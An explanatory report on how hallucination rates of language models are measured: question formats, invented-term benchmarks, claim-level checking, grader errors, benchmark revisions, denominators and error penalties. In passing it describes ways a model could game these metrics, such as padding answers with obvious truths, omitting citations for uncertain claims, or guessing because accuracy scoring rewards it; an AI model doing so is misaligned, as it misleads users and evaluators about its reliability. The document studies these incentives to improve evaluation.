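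On questions labeled "multiple-choice", evidently those with more than one correct option, ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking scored 87.3% and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 72.1%, down from Grok's 92.4% on single-choice questions. A model is far less likely to guess correctly when it must choose the full set of correct options. But the three groups contained different questions, so some of these gaps may reflect difficulty. Isolating the effect of format would require testing the same facts in every format.

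### Short answers

Multiple choice remains in use despite its faults because grading it is easy and exact. Every evaluator who grades the same responses gets the same result, and nobody has to decide whether the response "moves fats around" matches the reference answer "lipid transfer protein". The format also suits tasks in which the user chooses from a list, such as assigning a billing code.

Until recently, evaluators had few practical alternatives to multiple choice outside fields such as mathematics, where a program can check a typed answer. Chandak and colleagues argue that language models now make one possible, which they call answer matching. The evaluator removes the options and has the model being tested write its own answer. A second model then receives the question, that answer and the reference answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing.

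Chandak and colleagues tested the idea on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that also exists in a multiple-choice version. A program checked the free-form answers of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the researchers measured how well other scoring methods agreed with that program. They used Scott's π, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

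| Way of scoring | Agreement (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching the answer to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching the answer to the reference | 0.98 |

About 85% of multiple choice's disagreements were false positives, in which the model picked the right option but could not produce a right answer unaided. A hallucination rate from the multiple-choice version would miss these errors. The format also changed how some models ranked, so multiple choice does not raise every score by the same amount.

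Mathematics is a favorable test because the answers are short and their equivalence doesn't depend on wording. Chandak and colleagues therefore also graded free answers by hand on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Recent matching models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, and using these models cost no more than multiple-choice evaluation.

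The main obstacle is that many exam questions have no single correct answer without their options. If the question about the pregnant woman asked only for the best drug, a model might reply "cephalexin", another antibiotic that physicians use for urinary infections in pregnancy. The reference answer is nitrofurantoin, so a strict matcher would mark the reply wrong. Chandak and colleagues removed insufficiently specific questions from their hand-graded sets, and they suggest storing several correct answers for each question. Answer matching still gives better evidence than multiple choice for a chatbot whose users won't supply four options.

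### Asking about things that do not exist

The wording of a question can also imply that an answer exists. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested this with 62,411 invented terms and names, made by recombining parts of real ones. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and a pattern from the names of battles gave "Battle for Wagner". Jung and Gonen discarded any invented term or name that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text.

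Some prompts ask whether the thing exists. Others presuppose that it does by asking what it means, when it originated or where it was discovered. Jung and Gonen define the hallucination rate as the share of replies that do not abstain, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives these rates, in percent, for a subset of about 1,000 invented terms. The rates for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1 exclude replies that reached the length limit before giving a final answer.

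| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

GPT-OSS almost always recognized that a term did not exist when asked directly, but when asked what such a term meant, it gave an explanation in 41% of cases. A yes/no test of existence would have made it look much safer than it is. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the existence prompts, because "Does the term 'X' actually exist?" invites doubt. Other models did not always show this pattern. Llama 3.1 8B did better on questions about dates and places than on existence, and for invented names of events and works, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as badly on existence (29.3%)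 as on meaning (28.6%).

Some of the "meaning" errors are debatable. For example, levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, so a model that defines the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has made a reasonable inference. This definition counts as a hallucination unless the reply presents it as a guess from the parts of the phrase, in which case it counts as an abstention.

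PhantomBench also allows specialized medical models to be compared with their general counterparts, which earlier medical results did not. MedGemma 4B hallucinated on 47.2% of prompts about invented medical terms, compared with 90.1% for Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral 7B hallucinated more often than its counterpart, Mistral 7B (76.0% compared with 66.8%). Medical training can evidently raise or lower the rate.

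A low hallucination rate may still reflect general caution. When Jung and Gonen repeated the prompts with common, real concepts, the models that abstained most on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on real ones.

They propose that invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones, whose facts are hard to check in bulk. Across 64 combinations of model, prompt type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with those on rare concepts, but at only 0.322 with those on common ones. However, *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared matching short questions about invented and little-known artworks and research papers, and found that models tended to abstain on the invented ones but hallucinate on the little-known ones, perhaps because a faint memory of them leads to a guess.

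The two findings are compatible. Suppose one model abstains on 90% of invented items and 60% of rare ones, and another on 70% and 40%. The first model abstains more on both kinds of item, but both models abstain much less often on rare items. Invented items may therefore help to rank models while underestimating how often they hallucinate about obscure facts.

An abstention can contain errors when the reply is free text. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that the judge had classed as abstentions and found false or invented information about related topics in 11 of them. A grader has to check each statement in the reply to catch such errors.

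### Splitting a paragraph into claims

The reply "STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein that carries phosphatidylcholine and inhibits the mTOR pathway" contains three claims. The first two are true and the third is false. If the whole reply gets one mark, it has to be marked right or wrong, while grading each claim separately shows that one of the three is wrong.

Usually, a language model first rewrites the response as separate claims that each make sense alone, so "it inhibits the mTOR pathway" becomes "STARD10 inhibits the mTOR pathway". A checker then looks for evidence for or against each claim. SAFE, a widely used checker that Fan and colleagues describe, runs up to five web searches per claim and judges the claim from the search engine's snippets. It can miss evidence deeper in a page, such as a number in a table, and mark a true claim as unsupported.

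The results lead to two different hallucination rates. The rate per claim is the number of wrong claims divided by all checked claims. The rate per response is the share of responses with at least one wrong claim, and it rises with length. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong and errors are independent, a response with *m* claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>

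If each claim in an answer independently has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that the answer contains at least one false claim is 5% for one claim, 23% for five, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. A model's error rate per response can therefore rise sharply because it writes longer answers, even if its error rate per claim stays constant.

Errors often cluster in the same response, since one mistake can lead to several false statements. If 100 responses of ten claims each contain 50 wrong claims in total, the error rate per claim is 5%. Half the responses contain an error if each wrong claim is in a different response, but only 5% do if five responses contain all 50. An evaluator therefore can't convert between the per-claim and per-response rates without knowing how the errors are distributed.

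Longer answers can also make the rate per claim look better. A model that makes two difficult claims and gets one wrong has a rate of 50%. If it adds eight obvious truths, like the fact that proteins consist of amino acids, the rate drops to 10%, although the reader still gets the same false statement. A model can also keep its rate low by making only a few safe claims and leaving out what the user needed. An evaluator should report the number of claims per response along with both rates, and check separately whether the response covers the required points.

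### Several turns with citations

HalluHard applies claim checking to conversations. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. After each of the tested model's first two replies, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three replies. Each prompt includes an instruction to cite a source for factual claims.

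The checker extracts claims that come with a citation, searches for each source and reads its full text where possible, including PDFs. It then checks whether the source is real and correctly cited, and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, although its designers required answers that do not change. A check that only looked up the citation would have missed this error. The checker agreed with human annotators on whether sources supported claims in 87.9% of cases, while two annotators agreed with each other in 92.5%.

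To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three cited subjects and checked up to five claims per reply. Programming replies seldom cite sources, so the researchers had a judge read each entire reply and flag it if it installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist. The table gives hallucination rates in percent, with web search off and on.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search off | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search on | Claude Opus 4.5, search off | Claude Opus 4.5, search on |
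|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search helped most where the answer depended on documents, as in research and medicine. It did not help GPT-5.2 Thinking on legal questions or Claude Opus 4.5 on programming. The average across all four subjects needs careful interpretation because it combines rates per claim in three subjects with a rate per response in programming. Across those three subjects, search lowered Claude's average hallucination rate from 71.5% to 30.6% and GPT's from 60.9% to 45.7%.

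A true statement fails if it cites the wrong paper, so the 84% rate on research questions doesn't mean that 84% of the claims were false. Without search, a model has to remember both the fact and exactly where it appeared, which is much harder than answering the question. With search, Claude's citations to research papers failed the source check 7.0% of the time, down from 38.6%, but 29.5% of its claims lacked support in the cited source. Anyone who relies on linked sources should therefore open them, since a working link is weak evidence for the claim beside it.

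Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate can be as low as about 1% on LongFact, another test with long answers, so long answers do not produce high rates by themselves. LongFact's questions cover well-documented topics. Obscure subjects and the demand for exact citations probably account for much of the difference.

The legal results also show the effect of length. When Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning effort went from low to high, the share of its claims that were wrong fell only from 46.2% to 44.8%. But the number of checkable claims rose from 1,184 to 1,454, so the number of wrong ones rose from about 547 to 651. The true increase may be larger, because Fan and colleagues checked no more than five claims per reply. Their method also leaves out claims without a citation, so a model could improve its score by omitting citations for its least certain statements.

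In the three subjects with citations, later replies had higher hallucination rates than earlier ones. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. A single-turn test can't detect this. In programming, the rate fell with each turn. Fan and colleagues think this is because requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

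One weakness of this design is that the follow-up questions may be harder or easier than the opening ones. They also depend on the tested model's replies, so two models soon face different questions. To find out how much an early error matters, an evaluator could save the conversation, correct the false statements in the first reply, and ask the same follow-up again. If the second reply improves, the early error was part of the reason the original second reply was worse.

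## Grading the answers

When a model writes its own answer instead of picking a letter, reasonable graders can reach opposite verdicts on the same words.

### One answer under several graders

Suppose a question asks when a museum opened, the reference answer is "1998" and the model replies "1 October 1998".

The simplest grader is exact match. A program ignores differences in capitals and punctuation, then checks whether the response and the reference are identical. If the reference is "1998", the response "1 October 1998" fails. But some evaluators use the same name for a looser rule. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) counts a match whenever the reference appears anywhere in the response. Under that rule "1 October 1998" passes, but so does "It opened in 2001, not 1998", which contradicts the reference.

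Word-overlap F1, the usual SQuAD score, is 1/2 here because one of the response's three words appears in the reference (*P* = 1/3) and the reference's only word appears in the response (*R* = 1). A hallucination rate requires a yes-or-no judgment of each answer, so the evaluator also has to choose an F1 threshold.

ROUGE-L, a measure that researchers first used for summaries, works like F1 but takes word order into account. It replaces the number of shared words with the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with or without other words in between. "Arsenal beat Chelsea" and "Chelsea beat Arsenal" have an F1 of 1 but a ROUGE-L of 1/3. The museum date scores 1/2 on both measures. Kuhn and colleagues accepted answers with a ROUGE-L above 0.3. The museum date would pass that threshold but fail one of 0.6.

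The main problem is that both measures weight all words equally, and adjusting the threshold can't fix this. If the reference answer to another question is "1 October 1998" and the model answers "1 October 1999", both measures give 2/3. That is higher than the score for the correct museum answer, so any threshold that accepts the museum answer also accepts the wrong year.

A language model used as a judge can recognize that a full date includes the year, but its verdict depends on its instructions. Estienne and colleagues ask their judge whether the response is "semantically equivalent" to a stored answer. Strictly, a full date is not equivalent to a year, though a judge may well accept it. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of the testing firm Artificial Analysis includes a looser prompt for a test of reasoning over long documents, which requires the answer to be "consistent" with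 the official one. The full date clearly qualifies, but "the 1990s" might too, even though it doesn't answer the question.

A human expert can look up the museum's opening date. If it opened on 3 October 1998, the response contains a false detail that a comparison with "1998" cannot reveal. SimpleQA's rules would also mark the response correct, since the year is right. Experts still need a written rule for false details that the question didn't ask for, or they may disagree.

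| Grader | Verdict on "1 October 1998" when the reference is "1998" |
|---|---|
| Exact match, identical text | Wrong |
| Exact match, reference found in the response | Correct |
| Word-overlap F1 | 0.5, so the threshold decides |
| ROUGE-L | 0.5, so the threshold decides |
| Model judge, "equivalent" | Uncertain |
| Model judge, "consistent" | Correct |
| Human expert | Correct if the museum opened that day; otherwise the rules decide |

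### Errors that the grader adds

Estienne and colleagues measured how much an automatic grader can distort error rates on short answers. While developing a metric for systems that give both an answer and a confidence score, they found in early experiments that automatic grades on TriviaQA were often wrong. So they graded seven models' answers to 455 TriviaQA questions both automatically and by hand.

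For the automatic grades, a program first searched each response for any of the question's stored answers. If it found none, Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the response meant the same as one of them. For the human grades, the researchers accepted the responses to 256 questions without review because every system's response had passed the text search. They read the responses to the other 199.

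The table gives the percentage of answers graded wrong when each model received a plain request for its best guess.

| Model | Automatic grading | Human grading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 13.8 | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 24.6 | 20.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.7 | 25.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 33.6 | 30.3 | 3.3 |
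| Ministral 3 8B | 36.9 | 23.7 | 13.2 |

Every model scored lower under automatic grading than under human grading. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was about 14 answers. Human grading raised its accuracy only from 92.5% to 95.6%, but lowered its error rate by about two fifths. A grader that seems good enough for measuring a strong model's accuracy may therefore be too crude for measuring its hallucination rate.

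The difference also varied between models, which changed their ranking. Ministral came last under automatic grading but beat both Qwen models under human grading. Estienne and colleagues don't explain its 13-point gap, but the way Ministral phrased its answers may have affected the judge. When they asked it to give a probability along with its guess, its error rate fell from 36.9% to 31.2% under automatic grading, but only from 23.7% to 23.1% under human grading.

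Some of the excess errors may come from gaps in TriviaQA's lists of accepted answers rather than from the judge. The human grades may also miss some errors, because nobody reviewed the 256 questions that passed the text search. A response that mentioned the right name but gave a different answer would have gone unnoticed, so the true error rates could be slightly higher than the human-graded ones.

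The disagreement extends beyond these seven models. Estienne and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), which compared automatic and human grades for five other models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions and also found the automatic grades fragile. The choice of grader can also change which method of measuring a model's confidence appears best.

### Why long answers are harder to judge

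The TriviaQA prompts asked for a guess and no explanation. A longer answer gives the judge more to misread. Suppose the model writes a paragraph about the museum, including that the building was finished in 1998, and concludes that the museum opened in 1999. The text search will find "1998" and pass the response. A model judge may make the same mistake if it matches the year without checking the conclusion.

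Long answers can also name several candidates without settling on one, or begin with the right answer and later contradict it. An explanation can mislead a judge by making a wrong answer look well supported. A judge that assesses the argument instead of comparing the answer with the reference is relying on its own knowledge, which may contain the same misconception.

One remedy is to have the judge extract the final answer before comparing it with the reference. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, does this with a prompt that Artificial Analysis reproduces. The tested model has to give its explanation and its exact answer on separate lines. The judge copies out the final answer, or writes "None" if there isn't one, and then looks only for meaningful differences from the reference. The judge must not solve the problem itself or argue for another answer.

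Extracting the final answer makes the verdict on it more reliable, but the judge ignores false statements in the explanation. A response that gives the museum's opening year correctly but invents its founder would still count as correct. Extraction therefore suits tests of short facts. To measure hallucination in the whole paragraph, an evaluator has to check each claim.

Rubric grading can favor longer replies because they have more chances to mention the points that earn credit. Artificial Analysis adjusts its HealthBench scores for length, presumably for this reason.

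### Faulty questions and references

Even a perfect grader gives wrong grades when the benchmark contains errors. Before grading any answers, Estienne and colleagues read through their sample of TriviaQA and removed three kinds of faulty item.

- Some questions were malformed. One reads, "Who first drew Mickey Mouse when ?Disney first supplied the voice?"
- Some had answers that had changed since the question was written, such as the name of the last British man to reach a Grand Slam singles final in tennis.
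- Some had nonsensical or offensive text among the stored answers.

Outdated reference answers distort comparisons between models the most. When an answer is based on an older study, as some in PubMedQA are, a model with more recent knowledge can be marked wrong where an older model is marked right, which makes the better-informed model appear to hallucinate more.

It is unclear how common such items are in TriviaQA. Estienne and colleagues report drawing 450 questions and keeping 455 after discarding the faulty ones, so at least one of those numbers is wrong.

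Faulty references matter most for strong models. Suppose a share *f* of the references is wrong, and a model whose true error rate is *e* never happens to reproduce a wrong reference. The benchmark counts all its real errors, plus its correct answers to the faulty items:

measured error rate = *e* + *f*(1 − *e*)

If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model with a true error rate of 40% will have a measured rate of 41.8%, which hardly matters. A model with a true rate of 2% will have a measured rate of 4.9%, more than double. Even a model that made no errors would have a measured rate of 3%, so when the true rate is below 3%, most of the measured errors come from wrong reference answers.

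SimpleQA has also needed this kind of repair. Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found wrong reference answers, near-duplicate questions and an uneven spread of topics in the original, so they built *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed duplicates, rebalanced the topics and reconciled conflicting sources, which reduced the 4,326 questions to 1,000. They also revised the judge's instructions.

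A model's scores on the two versions aren't enough to determine how much the wrong references mattered. Correcting a reference raises the score of a model that answered correctly, but Haas and colleagues also wanted a more challenging set, and harder questions lower scores. To isolate the effect of the corrections, an evaluator would grade the same responses against both the old and the new references.

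### Counting a hedge as a hallucination

The categories a grader uses can change a model's measured hallucination rate even when nobody disputes any of the grades. *Score Calculation*, from the German infection research center Helmholtz HZI, describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names. Each name had the two-part Latin form that biologists use, and the right response was to decline because no such species exists.

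The researchers sorted responses by how much knowledge the model claimed to have: none, limited, moderate or extensive. If only moderate and extensive claims count as hallucinations, the best models hallucinated on 0% to 0.5% of the names and the weakest on about 65%. Counting limited claims as partial hallucinations raises the range to roughly 0.5% to 92%.

Both definitions are defensible. When a model answers that it has limited knowledge of an invented species, it still implies that it knows something about it. But the answer also warns the reader, which is why Kim and colleagues would not count a clearly hedged answer as a hallucination.

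Helmholtz HZI also combines the categories into a single score. A response earns 3 points for declining, 2 for claiming limited knowledge, 1 for moderate and 0 for extensive, and the score is the average over all 200 names. Very different models can therefore get the same score. A model that always claims limited knowledge scores 2, and so does one that declines two-thirds of the names and claims extensive knowledge of the rest. Publishing the number of responses in each category would let readers apply whichever definition suits them.

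### A new grader, then new questions

The benchmark AA-Omniscience changed both its grader and its questions within three months but kept its name. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score, which ranges from −100 to 100, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

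Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, has used three graders and two sets of questions.

| Period | Questions | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| From launch in November 2025 | 6,000 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| From the first half of 2026 | 6,000 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
| From August 6, 2026 | 6,000 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| From October 2026 | 3,000 | GPT-5.6 Luna |

Artificial Analysis first changed its grader after Google deprecated the old one. For the second change, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it chose GPT-5.6 Luna because it agreed strongly with human judgment, but the announcement gives no figure for that agreement. Most models' scores on the firm's Intelligence Index, an average over many benchmarks, changed by less than a point. The largest change was a rise of 2.7 points for Muse Spark 1.2.

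These figures show little about AA-Omniscience because the same update replaced the graders of two other benchmarks and revised a fourth test. AA-Omniscience accuracy made up only 8% of the index at the time, so a five-point rise in a model's accuracy would have added 0.4 points to its index. Individual hallucination rates could have shifted noticeably while the index barely changed.

The change also replaced a Google grading model with an OpenAI one. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies on some of its other tests, which grade the quality of long pieces of work, to reduce bias toward a judge's own model family, but AA-Omniscience has only one grader. Comparing a short answer with a reference leaves less room for favoritism, but the firm could check for such bias by comparing the old and new grades for each company's models.

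In October, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy to separate models. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Because the grader stayed the same, differences between scores before and after this change mostly reflect the changed questions. Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting appears on both the September leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience*, and its successor, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

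| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September, 6,000 questions | v1.1, 3,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 43 | 46 |
| Accuracy | 67% | 68% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | About 24% | About 22% |

The last row is accuracy minus the net score. The small improvement in these figures more likely comes from the new test than from a change in the model. An improvement is also unusual, as Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on the new version because the easy questions are gone. Perhaps Fable 5.1 gained more from the corrected questions than it lost from the missing easy ones, but overall scores can't show whether it did. Scoring the model on only the unaltered questions that appear in both versions would separate the effect of the changes from ordinary variation between runs.

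Comparisons over longer periods combine the effects of even more changes. In the first half of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with a net score of 33. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version with 54. Some of that 21-point gap surely reflects a better model, but the two models answered different questions and had different graders. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

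Developers may train on published questions, so replacing them makes sense. The new version also has a public portion. At its launch, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models. If models later improve on the public questions alone, that will suggest contamination.

### Checking a grader

An evaluator can estimate a grader's errors by having people grade a random sample of the responses, without seeing the automatic grades or which model wrote each answer. Having two people grade each response shows how often the rules are unclear. The sample has to include responses the grader accepted as well as ones it rejected. Reviewing only the rejections takes less work, but it can only lower the model's measured error rate, because reviewers never see the wrong answers that the grader accepted.

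Overall agreement between the grader and the people is a poor summary. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, a useless grader that accepts everything will agree with people 95% of the time and find none of the errors. Two other numbers are more informative: *r*, the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and *a*, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. With a true error rate *e*, the grader will report

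*m* = *e*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

An evaluator who knows *r* and *a* can work backward to the true rate:

*e* = (*m* − *r*) / (1 − *a* − *r*)

For example, if a grader rejects 3% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a measured error rate of 7.5% corresponds to a true rate of about 5.2%. The accuracy of this correction depends on the sample. With 200 correct answers, an estimate of 3% for *r* has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is large next to a true error rate of 5%. The correction also has to be made separately for each model, because one that suited the Qwen models on TriviaQA would have left most of Ministral's excess errors in place.

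If models are allowed to abstain, the evaluator should report agreement separately for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, because confusing a wrong answer with an abstention changes the hallucination rate but not the accuracy.

Anyone publishing a rate should also name the version of the questions, the grading model and its prompt. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who republishes Artificial Analysis scores in a gallery of models, stores the date he collected them and checks the index version before updating any score. Without that check, a change in the test could look like a change in a model on a chart.

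When evaluators have to replace a grader, they can run the old and new ones on the same saved responses and publish both results. This takes little extra work because the tested models don't have to answer again, but it must be done before the old grader becomes unavailable. A company can withdraw a commercial model at any time, so it is safer to grade with an open model and keep a copy. Chandak and colleagues' results suggest that even a small open model can grade adequately when answers are short and unambiguous.

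## Scoring wrong answers and abstentions

After grading, an evaluator has to combine the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions into a score. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. Its accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

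### Three denominators

A hallucination rate can be the number of wrong answers divided by all questions, by the questions the model attempted, or by the questions it did not get right. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5-mini attempted 36.8 and did not get 84.0 right, including those it did not attempt.

| Measure (%) | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.0 | 20.6 | How often a question gets a right answer |
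| Wrong, out of all questions | 20.8 | 76.8 | How often a question gets a wrong answer |
| Wrong, out of attempted questions | 56.5 | 78.9 | How likely an answer is to be wrong, once the model gives one |
| Wrong, out of non-correct responses | 24.8 | 96.7 | How often the model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer |
| Net score (correct minus wrong) | −4.8 | −56.2 | Whether right answers outnumber wrong ones |

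GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate is therefore 21%, 57% or 25%, depending on the denominator. The 57% figure is the share of its answers that were wrong, which is the relevant rate for someone who already has an answer. GPT-5-mini abstained often, but the answers it did give were still unreliable. However, the share of answers that are wrong doesn't reflect how often a model answers, so a model that got one question right and declined the other 4,325 would have a hallucination rate of 0%.

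Dividing wrong answers by all questions gives the rate at which a user would get wrong answers to questions of the same difficulty. Dividing them by non-correct responses (wrong answers plus abstentions) is an attempt to separate bluffing from ignorance by leaving out the questions the model got right. But this denominator shrinks as a model learns. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its rate is 20/50, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%.

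Journalists sometimes give the wrong denominator for hallucination rates. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, and describes the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. The two figures can't be shares of the same total because they add up to 142%. The 88% applies to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so about 40% of all its responses were wrong.

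### Why guessing never loses on accuracy

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday. If it abstains, it scores 0. If it names a random date, it has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses would average about 3 right answers and 997 wrong ones. Its accuracy would be about 0.3%, higher than the 0% of a model that always abstains.

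Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under any grader that awards only 1 or 0 and gives every abstention 0. This holds whatever probability the model assigns to each possible answer, because some answer always has a chance of being correct and a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention.

They also explain why a model has plausible guesses to offer. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing valid text with the simpler task of telling valid text from errors. They build a test that is half valid text and half random errors, and count the model as accepting a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

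error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| is the number of valid texts, and δ is the difference between the total probability of the accepted texts under the model and their total probability in the training data. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For birthdays |*V*|/|*E*| is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't classify ones it has never seen as right or wrong, and the formula implies it will also write false ones.

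In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. This result covers only the pretrained model. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but abstaining will lower its score if the developer judges that training by accuracy.

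### Charging for errors

The usual remedy is an error penalty, which several exams for people also use. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

Answering beats abstaining when the expected score is above zero, which means *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). The table shows this threshold for four penalties, along with the expected score for an answer that is 60% likely to be right. The last two columns show the SimpleQA results rescored with each penalty, in points per 100 questions.

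| Penalty *L* | Answer only if *p* exceeds | Expected score at *p* = 60% | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | −46.4 | −209.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −171.2 | −670.6 |

The penalty *L* is 0 for plain accuracy and 1 for the net score. GPT-5-mini scores higher here once *L* exceeds 0.08, so even a small penalty changes which model ranks first.

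A small penalty may still reward blind guessing. Med-HALT deducts 0.25 points for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so it gains 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06 points on average. Cancelling the gain from random guessing among *n* options requires a penalty of 1/(*n* − 1), or one third of a point for four options.

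An evaluator can create the same incentive by rewarding abstentions instead of penalizing wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0, the model should answer only when its probability of being correct, *p*, exceeds *t*. Setting *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) gives the same threshold as a penalty of *L*, so awarding 0.75 points for abstaining is equivalent to deducting 3 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues consider the reward version easier to understand.

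*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) rewards abstention in a test with longer answers. Each question asks for an overview of a person or thing that includes three particular facts, such as Robin Williams' occupation, birthplace and children. Each correct fact earns a point, and an abstention earns one point in total. Answering therefore scores higher than abstaining if the model would get more than one of the three facts right on average. But a reply with one correct fact and two invented ones earns the same score as "I don't know".

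### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks to see whether any gave credit for admitting uncertainty. Eight came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two leaderboards that combine existing tests: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, Omni-MATH, WildBench, BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR and the hardest level of MATH. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam.

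Nine of the ten benchmarks give essentially no credit for "I don't know". WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real user requests, is the partial exception. Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. So an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a reply containing a hallucination.

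The review is a good check of what these leaderboards reward, but it covers a small selection of benchmarks chosen for their popularity as of mid-2025. HELM's wider collection includes tests where "I don't know" is the right answer, such as BBQ, which asks questions that invite social stereotypes. On a programming task, a wrong attempt may do less harm than a false fact because the user can run the code and see it fail.

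Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the popular tests because a separate hallucination test has little influence alongside many accuracy scores. Artificial Analysis has since built a version of the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam that includes an option to decline. This removes one obstacle to abstaining, but a model can improve its score by declining only if a wrong answer scores lower than declining does.

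### Telling the model the penalty

Evaluators have usually applied penalties after the test, without telling the model. If the prompt doesn't state whether an error loses 0 points or 9, the model can't set the right confidence threshold for answering. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state in the question how errors and abstentions are scored. Under an open rubric with no penalty for errors, the model should always guess.

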